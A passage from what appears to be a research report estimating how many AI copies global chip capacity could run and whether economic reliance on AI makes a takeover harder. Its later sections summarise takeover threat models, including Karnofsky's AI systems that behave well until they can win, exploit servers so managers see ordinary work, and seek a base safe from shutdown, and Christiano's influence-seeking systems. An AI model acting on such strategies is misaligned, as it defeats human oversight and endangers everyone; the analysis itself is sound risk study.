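| All of that, plus hyperscaler spending at its 2023 level | Just over 20% |

The last row is probably too high as a long-run estimate, because much of what hyperscalers bought in 2023 was ordinary servers and buildings. For a year or two, though, it could be far too low, because hyperscalers account for about three-quarters of current spending and could pay for most of that with their own cash if their executives still believed in the race. Secret military capacity could raise the figure in any row.

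Present or expected paying demand therefore supports most of the capacity being built worldwide, and premise 1 is roughly right about the total. But a small share of that total could still run many copies of an AI. If chip makers have sold 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 3% of them is 1.5 million. On Karnofsky's assumptions, each could run about 20 human-level copies, or 30 million in all. Chinese chips do less work for the same power, so the real number would be lower, but even a tenth as many, 3 million, would match the millions of copies in Amodei's scenario.

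## When models improve faster than capacity can grow

The number of copies a fleet can run depends on both the model and the chips. A developer can release a new model in a day, but the chips that serve it were usually ordered a year or more earlier, when models were weaker and less in demand. A sudden gain in ability can therefore raise demand long before new construction can raise capacity.

### How long capacity takes to catch up

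Suppose a new model raises demand fivefold overnight and demand then stays level. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, it catches up after

ln 5 ÷ ln g years.

Europe 2031 puts current capacity growth at about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would reach 4.8 times its starting level in two years, which is about how long catching up would take. If developers also get three times as much work out of each chip every year, effective capacity grows 6.6-fold a year (2.2 × 3), and catching up takes about ten months. The table includes other rates.

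| Yearly growth | What the rate describes | Time to meet a fivefold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | Growth that Europe 2031 expects by 2031 | 7 years |
| 2.2-fold | Current growth, according to Europe 2031 | 2 years |
| 3.4-fold | Epoch AI's estimate of capacity to run a fixed model | 16 months |
| 4.6-fold | Li's measure of capacity to run agents | 13 months |
| 6.6-fold | 2.2-fold growth with efficiency tripling | 10 months |

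If capacity growth slows as Europe 2031 forecasts, a jump in 2031 would cause a much longer shortage than the same jump today, unless efficiency gains made up the difference.

Demand may also keep rising after the jump. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, at a fixed model size and price, was growing about tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold. At those rates the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples every year, so prices must rise, developers must ration use, or users must move to smaller models. The tenfold figure is rough because it relies partly on Google's token counts.

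Epoch AI also estimated the potential demand from programmers alone. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at rates like these, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. At the high end of demand, those chips could serve all the engineers if their agents used the shorter prompts, but only a fraction of them with the longer ones.

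### More work from the same chips

The assumption that efficiency triples each year falls within a wide range of estimates. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that such costs fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

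*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Using about 21,000 posted prices and adjusting for the quality of each model, Zhu estimated that prices roughly halved each year. The estimated rate changed by about two-thirds when he left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. He also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token.

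All of these estimates measure prices, which can fall because software improves, chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Combining the whole 13-fold gain with the growth in capacity, which already includes better chips, would count them twice. If a dollar of chips buys 49% more performance each year, the other causes account for about an 8.7-fold gain (13 ÷ 1.49). Tripling is therefore a cautious assumption on Epoch AI's figures and an optimistic one on Zhu's.

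The gains also apply to a fixed level of ability. A company satisfied with what last year's model could do needs far fewer chips for the same work this year, but one that always wants the newest model may save nothing. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, everyday users will move to smaller models, which soon match the current best, and the largest models will go to uses such as coding, where customers can pay for them.

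### The coding-agent surge of early 2026

Coding agents produced a jump of this kind. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) traces it to November 2025, when use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose sharply. The paper reports that long agent tasks now make up most of the traffic on chips serving customers, and that spending on agents by OpenAI's business customers overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

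Anthropic (2026) announced in early April that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, and that this caused its "difficulties with compute" (Fortune, 2026).

Annualized rates make the forecasting error look larger than it was. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold in a quarter, and 80-fold growth in a year is about threefold in a quarter. If usage grew in line with revenue, Anthropic ended the quarter needing roughly 1.7 times the capacity that tenfold growth would have required. The extra was still far more than anyone could build in three months. Anthropic may also have ordered less capacity than tenfold growth would require, since Amodei considered buying on that assumption too risky.

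Long prompts made the shortage worse, because chips generate far fewer tokens when processing them. When customers switch from short questions to long agent tasks, they can use up a fleet's capacity even if the number of tokens it generates stays the same.

Customers felt the shortage mainly through limits on use. Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. The main developers have mostly kept existing subscription prices unchanged and added more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's $200 plan alongside its $20 one. Lowering quotas at an unchanged price is a hidden price increase, since a $20 plan that allows a third less use costs 50% more per unit of use.

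Posted prices showed little sign of the shortage. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. But developers were paying more and more to rent chips.

In April, Anthropic signed its largest computing deal up to that time, for several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips. But Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reports that this capacity would only start coming online in 2027. In May, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, an existing data center, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. This deal helped much sooner because it moved chips from one developer to another rather than adding to the world's supply.

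Reassigning existing chips can meet a large jump in demand, up to a point. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their needs had risen fivefold, they would have required 100% to 150% of the world's total.

The surge fits premise 1 of the demand argument, because Anthropic signed for more capacity once customers had shown they would pay. But for much of 2026, customers wanted more copies than the available chips could run.

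### From chips to copies

The number of copies a developer can run at once is

copies = capacity × share used to run them ÷ computing per copy.

Capacity takes years to change, but in a day a developer can change the share of it used to run copies of a model, and the computing each copy needs changes with each new model. If the developer doubles that share and halves the computing per copy, it can run four times as many copies without buying more chips.

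In October 2025 Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI, estimating how many "digital workers" its hardware could supply for tasks that AI could already do. The first step was to estimate how many tokens the company's models produced each day, which Epoch AI did in two ways:

- **From hardware.** OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. They could perform about 10^25 operations a day. Each GPT-5 token probably took 100 to 600 billion operations, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
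- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for API customers, this comes to 20 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour workday. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In software tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. That reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

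Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the fleet was large by Karnofsky's standard. Epoch AI also warned that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because its models lacked many human skills.

Comparing models with the human brain gives a different answer. If a worker needs 10^15 operations a second, hardware that performs 10^25 operations a day can run only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14, the same hardware can run about a million.

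### A million fast copies on 6% of the chips

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. In his April 2025 compute forecast for the scenario, Romeo Dean projected that the leading developer would be running about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 1% of the 100 million Dean expected to exist worldwide.

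These copies would do research inside the company, so their number doesn't depend on customer demand. Dean keeps the share at 6% because additional AI researchers would have too few chips for their experiments. He gives experiments 35% of the company's computing power.

The forecast also shows that a count of copies means little without their speed. Dean considers 1,000 specialized chips, equal in computing power to 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion weights. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but reduces the chips' total output by 93%. Dean's quarterly figures are also lower than his headline figure, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027.

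Dean's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected a total of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and recent sales growth implies about 50 million. The number of copies is more speculative because it also depends on the best model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Kokotajlo and colleagues added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

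### Newer estimates

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (October 2026) made a newer estimate. They started from the high-speed memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many AI chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the best current models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

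Two blogs have made simpler estimates. Milkweed's *Compute as People* calculated that, on tasks models can already complete, an H100 does about as much work in half an hour as an expert does in an hour. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) used three methods, one of which starts from how many AI workers the industry's revenue could pay for.

| Estimate | Resources | Number | Unit |
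|---|---|---|---|
| Milkweed | 4 million H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | 8 million | Worker running nonstop |
| Dean, April 2025 | 6% of one company's chips, end of 2027 | 1 million | Copy at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million | Eight-hour working day |
| 01.me, March 2026 | Worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 40-hour week |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33–171 million, or 1.9 billion with a cheaper model | Agent running nonstop |

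The table's units differ too much to show a trend, but 01.me's figures help show how far paying demand limits the number of copies. It put the industry's annualized revenue at about $90 billion, or roughly $13,000 for each of its 6.8 million AI workers. At that price, 317 million AI workers, the number of copies in Karnofsky's scenario, would cost $4.2 trillion a year. They would cost about $320 billion if prices fell 13-fold in a year, as on Epoch AI's measure, and $2.1 trillion if prices only halved, as Zhu estimated. The number of copies that the same customer spending can support therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

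Li and Bye also estimated that if 20% of the computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. They compared this with AI developers' likely revenue, which would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Prices will probably fall, which would narrow the gap, but there may still be far more agents than paying work for them. Companies that order chips during a shortage receive them a year or two later, when the shortage may have turned into a glut.

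### Does slow reasoning keep the numbers down?

Ord's objection to very large numbers of copies was that step-by-step reasoning takes more computing per copy.

According to Epoch AI's figures, a person thinks through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million on an hour-long software task, or about 3 to 33 times as many. The extra tokens greatly reduced the number of digital workers, but still left millions at one company. Even so, an hour-long task cost only $1 to $10, whereas a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same work.

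The objection is stronger for tasks at the limit of what models can do, such as those that cost OpenAI's o3 about $3,000 each. If the price of that ability fell tenfold a year, the fast end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the same task would cost $3 after three years. Zhu's results suggest that customers may not get these savings, because they switch to models that reason for longer. But a developer that wanted as many copies as possible could keep using the cheaper model.

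GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a version of Ord's argument, adds that the extra computing power makes every copy of a model more expensive to run if developers use it each time the model answers a question. Copies can stay cheap to run if developers instead use it during training, to teach the model to reach the same answers with less reasoning.

### A new model on an old fleet

Premise 4 is that large fleets exist mainly in economies that already rely on AI. A sudden jump in model ability affects this premise in two opposite ways. Suppose a fleet can run 100 million copies of a model that businesses have used safely for years, and then a much stronger model arrives that needs ten times as much computing per copy.

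Even if operators switch the whole fleet to the new model, they can run only 10 million copies of it at first. Those copies will be expensive, and most will probably go to customers who already have valuable uses for AI. This scarcity supports premise 4 and gives people some time to learn how the new model behaves. But effective capacity grows 6.6-fold a year, so the fleet could run 66 million copies after one year and about 440 million after two.

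The second effect works against the argument. Customers paid for the chips because they trusted the old model, but the same chips can run the new one without another loan, building permit or power connection. The economy relies on AI, so premise 4 is true. But people gained their experience and built their safeguards with a weaker model, so there is less support for premise 6, that such an economy is harder to take over. Businesses might also switch quickly, since software that calls one model can often call its replacement after a small change.

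Memory somewhat limits switching existing chips to a new model. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up about 5 terabytes when each weight uses 4 bits. It fits on one rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, but it would need more than 50 H100s before storing any users' data. If the new model is much larger than the old one, older chips may run it poorly. This limit wouldn't apply if the new model were better but no larger.

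A developer can also give the first copies to its own staff. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow from 1% of a company's chips to 64% in six months, so its growth would soon have to slow or it would displace customers. In the example above, a developer that controlled the fleet and set aside a tenth of it for research could run a million copies of the new model on the first day, before selling access to anyone.

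## How much capacity serves customers, and how far the economy depends on it

Developers already keep a large part of their chips for their own research, and much of the world's other AI hardware has little to do with chatbots or agents. If most chips served customers, it would be easier to accept premise 2 of the demand argument, that paying for a very large fleet requires wide use of AI, and premise 4, that large fleets exist mainly where the economy already relies on AI.

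### What the chips were doing at the end of 2025

Nobody publishes a breakdown of the world's AI chips by use, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives enough detail about the largest companies to attempt one. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 40% of its computing went to serving users.

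The estimates for Google and Meta involve more guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models used about 35% of that half, mostly to answer requests from business customers, and 57% of the other half. The rest of the other half ran advertising, translation, maps and other services. For Meta, Epoch AI assigns just over half of the computing to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy".

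Free and paid use are even harder to separate. The only breakdown comes from a newsletter, beyond10x's *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, which cites the research firm Sacra. It attributes about 66% of OpenAI's inference spending to paying users and 34% to free users.

The table applies these percentages to Epoch AI's median estimates and to a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

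| Use, December 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid inference at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud | 1.6 | 10% | Reported spending, and a guess for Google |
| Free ChatGPT use | 0.3 | 2% | One secondary source |
| Research and training at OpenAI and Anthropic, including their own agents | 1.6 | 10% | Reported spending |
| Google DeepMind's other work, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI | 2.6 | 16% | No split between research and consumer products |
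| Advertising, recommendations and other services at Google and Meta | 1.6 | 10% | Mostly guesswork |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% | What remains of the total |

By this estimate, Google and Meta used about as many chips for advertising and similar services as the three leading sellers of language models used for paying customers. The figure in the first row is slightly too high because some of Anthropic's users pay nothing. But it leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as many as 0.4 million.

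The main problem is the last row, which Epoch AI doesn't try to divide among smaller developers, open models, biology, robotics and other likely uses. Many of these users pay. If all of them did, paid use would account for 62% of the total instead of 10%. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, which Epoch AI considers possible, every share above the last row would be a third larger.

The shares also measure spending or installed chips, not work done. Epoch AI notes that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a model's final training run, because experiments fail, need debugging or leave machines idle. Final runs made up a small part of research spending at all three developers it examined, so much of the research capacity goes to experiments that a developer could pause to run more copies.

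### Whether more of the fleet is moving to customers

OpenAI has shifted its computing spending toward serving users. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so inference made up about 26% of the total. A year later, inference's share was about half.

Anthropic's accounts seem to show an even larger shift, though they are easy to misread. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) show that computing costs rose 3.8-fold over the year, while revenue rose 14-fold.

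Anthropic could have earned far more revenue without giving customers a larger share of its chips, because the cost of serving each dollar of revenue must have fallen sharply. In 2025, inference alone cost it about 60 cents per dollar of revenue ($2.7 billion ÷ $4.5 billion). In the second quarter of 2026, its entire computing bill, including research, was less than that per dollar of revenue.

Developers' own agents have the opposite effect. They fall under the research rows of the table, and no public figure separates them, but their use at OpenAI has been growing quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A developer that believes this has reason to keep chips for its own agents even while customers are waiting.

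Paid use also isn't quite the same as paying demand, because prices may not cover costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, against $6 billion of revenue. If paying users accounted for 66% of that spending, serving them cost about $2.6 billion, or 44 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI tracks a related figure internally, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users (Fortune, 2025). On these estimates, paying users covered the cost of inference for themselves and for free users, but not the cost of research.

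Even that margin may overstate the business's profitability. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points out that competition has pushed developers to set low prices and that partnerships give them discounted computing. If the discounts ended, some paid use would have to cost more or stop.

### What it means for an economy to rely on AI

Counting the chips that serve customers still leaves open how much those customers need them. Economic embedding, or reliance on AI, has three parts:

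- **Breadth** is the share of firms that use AI in their work.
- **Depth** is the share of those firms' tasks that AI does.
- **Reversibility** is how much of that work could continue, by other means, if AI stopped.

A rough measure multiplies them. If b is the share of firms, d the share of their work and s the share of that work that would stop, the direct loss is

b × d × s.

Suppose 20% of firms use AI, as in the EU in 2025. Suppose also that AI does 15% of the work in those firms and that a third of that work would stop during a month without AI (both numbers are invented). The direct loss is then 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.33, or about 1% of the economy's work. The formula treats all firms as the same size. It also ignores links between them, which can make the real loss much larger. If AI handled only 1% of a bank's work but that 1% approved payments, the bank's customers would have to stop work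 too.

Revenue is a poor substitute for this measure. If AI prices halve and a company's usage doesn't change, its bill halves but it relies on AI as much as before. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers can mostly leave at short notice, but this doesn't show how much they depend on AI either. A firm that can switch from Anthropic to OpenAI in an afternoon may still be unable to work without AI.

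Popularity is a worse proxy for how far the economy depends on AI. OpenAI removed the limit on text messages in the free version of ChatGPT on August 10, 2026, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026). A change like that can greatly increase use within a week without making any business more dependent on AI.

### A hospital, a software firm and a search engine

Three hypothetical organizations show how the definition works in practice.

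| Organization | After a day without AI | After a year without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital where AI writes up appointments and picks out urgent scans | Doctors type their own notes and read scans in order of arrival, so patients wait longer | The hospital has hired more typists and radiologists, if it can find them |
| A software firm whose agents write most of its code | The product still runs, but new features are late | The firm has more programmers and sells fewer new products |
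| A search engine that uses AI to rank pages and choose advertisements | Results get much worse and advertising income collapses | Engineers have rebuilt an older, weaker system |

The software firm probably has the largest AI bill, yet it loses the least on the first day. But if its product calls a language model every time a customer clicks a button, the product stops at once. Two software firms with the same AI bill can therefore depend on AI to very different degrees.

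How easily the hospital could stop using AI depends on its staff. In the first year after it adopts AI, everyone remembers how to work without it. Ten years later, the hospital may have let the typists go and trained a generation of radiologists who have never sorted a full day's scans themselves. Switching the AI off would then be much harder, even if it were still doing the same tasks.

The search engine is the hardest of the three to fit to the definition. It depends on AI the most, and its users pay nothing for the AI. But it depends on ranking systems, a kind of AI that companies used long before chatbots. The search engine could immediately remove the AI-written summaries above its results with little harm.

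Any claim that an economy relies on AI needs to specify the kind of AI. The demand argument concerns general-purpose models that can act as agents, because Karnofsky's and Amodei's scenarios involve those systems. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, partly because of recommendation systems, but relying on these systems gives people almost no practice in supervising agents. However, many of the chips that run these older services could run agents instead. On Karnofsky's assumptions, they could run about 30 million copies.

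### Where AI does most of its work

AI adoption seems to be deepest in software, where coding agents drove the revenue surge of early 2026. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to developers and businesses adopting two agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. You and Bye list large projects and broad automation of office work outside coding as possible next steps.

This concentration matters for premise 2, because an industry that makes up a small part of the economy appears to supply a large part of AI revenue. The effects could still spread beyond that industry, because almost every large company runs on software. A bank that has never bought an AI subscription may depend on code that agents wrote. But switching the agents off would leave that code running, and the bank would have trouble only later, when something broke and nobody at its software supplier understood the code.

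Research papers are a rare source of data on both the breadth and the depth of AI use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal review) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models. Some researchers presumably use AI without saying so, and part of the increase could come from a new custom of acknowledging it. Even so, the mathematics figures show that breadth can grow several times over in four months and that depth can lag far behind.

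OpenAI named practical adoption as its focus for 2026, which suggests it thinks customers are not yet getting most of what its models could offer.

Outages could in principle measure reversibility directly, by showing which work stops. A short outage at one supplier is a weak test because customers can wait an hour or send their requests to a competitor, so it would only show how much they depend on that supplier. Measuring their dependence on AI itself would require an outage at all the main suppliers that lasts too long for customers to wait out.

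### A $200 billion market and a trillion dollars of building

A generative AI market of nearly $200 billion a year is a little under 0.2% of world output, based on Epoch AI's figure of almost 1% for nearly $1 trillion. The share You and Bye give, about 0.1%, better fits the $100 billion earned by OpenAI and Anthropic. If American customers had paid the whole $200 billion, it would be about 0.6% of US output.

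These percentages slightly overstate AI's place in the economy, because output counts only the value that each business adds, while revenue also includes what the business pays its suppliers. They could also greatly understate how much the economy depends on AI. Hardly anything would work without electricity, for example, yet at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the world's electricity costs about $3 trillion a year, less than 3% of world output.

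AI is unlikely to be in that position yet. If every dollar spent on it replaced ten dollars of human work, the whole market would replace $2 trillion of work, still under 2% of world output, and some of that is probably work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Most of the spending is also recent. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of only about $7 billion at the end of 2024, so most firms that rely on AI now managed without much of it two years earlier.

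By the end of 2025, enough chips were already running to support Karnofsky's 317 million copies, while the two leading developers' combined run rate was only about 0.03% of world output. No available model could do everything a person can, so the chips could not yet supply human-level workers. But a better model could arrive without any new chips.

Premise 2 therefore fails for a fleet of today's size. Customers' payments for generative AI alone could not have funded nearly $1 trillion of building in 2026. Hyperscalers contributed profits from their older businesses, and investors contributed the rest. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026.

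The premise looks much stronger for much larger fleets. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers used most of the world's AI chips, continuing to quadruple their computing power each year would require capital spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of present world output. Neither advertising profits nor venture capital could cover that much for long. Epoch AI thinks this growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

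Until then, the developers can grow by taking chips from other uses. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The two companies would have to pay for those chips, but the world would not have to build chips any faster. A count of all AI chips would not show most of this increase in the chips available to run the best models.

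### From a large fleet to a dependent economy

Premise 4 can be restated as a question of probability. If an economy has a large fleet, how likely is it to rely on AI? Bayes' rule answers this from three numbers. With E for embedding and L for a large fleet,

P(E given L) = P(L given E) × P(E) ÷ [P(L given E) × P(E) + P(L given not E) × P(not E)].

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at its chips, one thinks an economy is as likely as not to rely on AI. Suppose a large fleet is 80% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't. Then

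0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

This is close to what a defender of premise 4 has in mind. Now suppose that state programs, speculative building and chips left over from a bust make large fleets more common in economies that don't rely on AI, raising the 20% to 50%. The answer becomes

0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%.

A large fleet is still evidence that the economy relies on AI, since it raises the probability from 50% to 62%. But the chance that the economy doesn't rely on AI is now 38%, nearly double the earlier 20%. The result depends just as much on the 50% starting assumption.

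| Chance of embedding before seeing the fleet | If 20% of economies without embedding have large fleets | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 62% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favors the right-hand column for fleets of the present size. Companies built the present fleet mostly ahead of demand, and a good part of it serves research, advertising or users who pay nothing. But the 370-gigawatt fleet that Europe 2031 forecasts would need trillions of dollars of revenue a year, and it is hard to see how an economy could pay that for something it barely used. For a fleet of that size, 20% may even be too high.

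Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for fleets many times larger than today's. The scenarios that Amodei and Karnofsky describe need far fewer chips than that, so a fleet could become large enough for a takeover several years before anyone could infer much from its size about how far the economy relied on it.

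## Access and dependence: what embedded AI can reach, and the cost of switching it off

By the time an economy relies on AI, its companies and government offices have given AI systems accounts, money, machinery and a say in decisions. Many people have also stopped practicing the work that AI now does. Both changes could make a takeover easier, whereas premise 6 of the demand argument is that reliance on AI makes an economy harder to take over.

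### How useful systems gain influence

In the main scenario of Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, AI systems behave well until they have a good chance of winning. Companies willingly let them take part in high-level decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. But people could still attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so Karnofsky thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown.

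He suggests several ways to get one. Human allies could rent the property in their own names, in exchange for valuable inventions or because they were threatened. AI systems could exploit security holes in the company servers they already run on, so that managers see ordinary work while the servers do something else. Systems that already operate military drones could defend a piece of territory. Embedding helps with most of these plans, because a system that nobody uses has no access to company servers or drones.

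Karnofsky assumes hostile AI systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, explains how such systems could arise and spread. Training keeps whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, since doing so gains it influence, so training may fail to weed it out. At first it gains influence by being useful, for example by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice. Now and then an AI system fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, and people fix the problem. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for stronger precautions.

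In Christiano's scenario, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they care more about how much they would control after a collapse. He expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and the disruption pushes others into conditions they were never trained for. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

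Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, and he thinks it might catch them while they are still too clumsy to perform well. But he finds it hard to see how people could withstand this kind of failure without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence on AI.

### What agents could reach in early 2026

Agents' access today looks much narrower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's API, such as running code or sending messages. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

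People loosen their control over AI as they gain experience with it. New users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it work without having to approve each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. However, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to notice. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment.

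Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see how they fitted together. Opening an account, moving money into it and renting a server might each look harmless and reversible on its own. The figures are nearly a year old, and a system that behaved well only until it had a better opportunity would produce the same figures. They are good evidence of how much access agents had, but weak evidence of what agents would do with more access.

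AI systems could also come to control money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses companies that AI systems would run and people would own. If such a company did well, its owner might pay the AI systems a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The paper argues that people could still vote and regulate AI, in response to the objection that the arrangement would hasten a loss of human power.

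### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could keep the vote and still lose their influence, even if no AI system set out to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these institutions on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought.
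3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If the losses add up, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually struggle to meet basic needs.

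The argument depends mostly on the second step. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy mostly consists of people working for other people. Governments need citizens too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

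Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers, and a general strike stops half of all human work. The government loses 40% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI companies instead pay most of the taxes and workers pay only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue. The workers still have all their legal rights, including the right to strike, but they have lost most of their bargaining power.

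Competition makes this process hard to resist. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes two investment firms with equally good trading AI. One has a team study each recommendation before acting, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort the values expressed in that work, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

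Governments could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem elsewhere, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. They conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An important test is therefore whether they could still switch AI off or manage with much less of it.

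### Objections about owners and resistance

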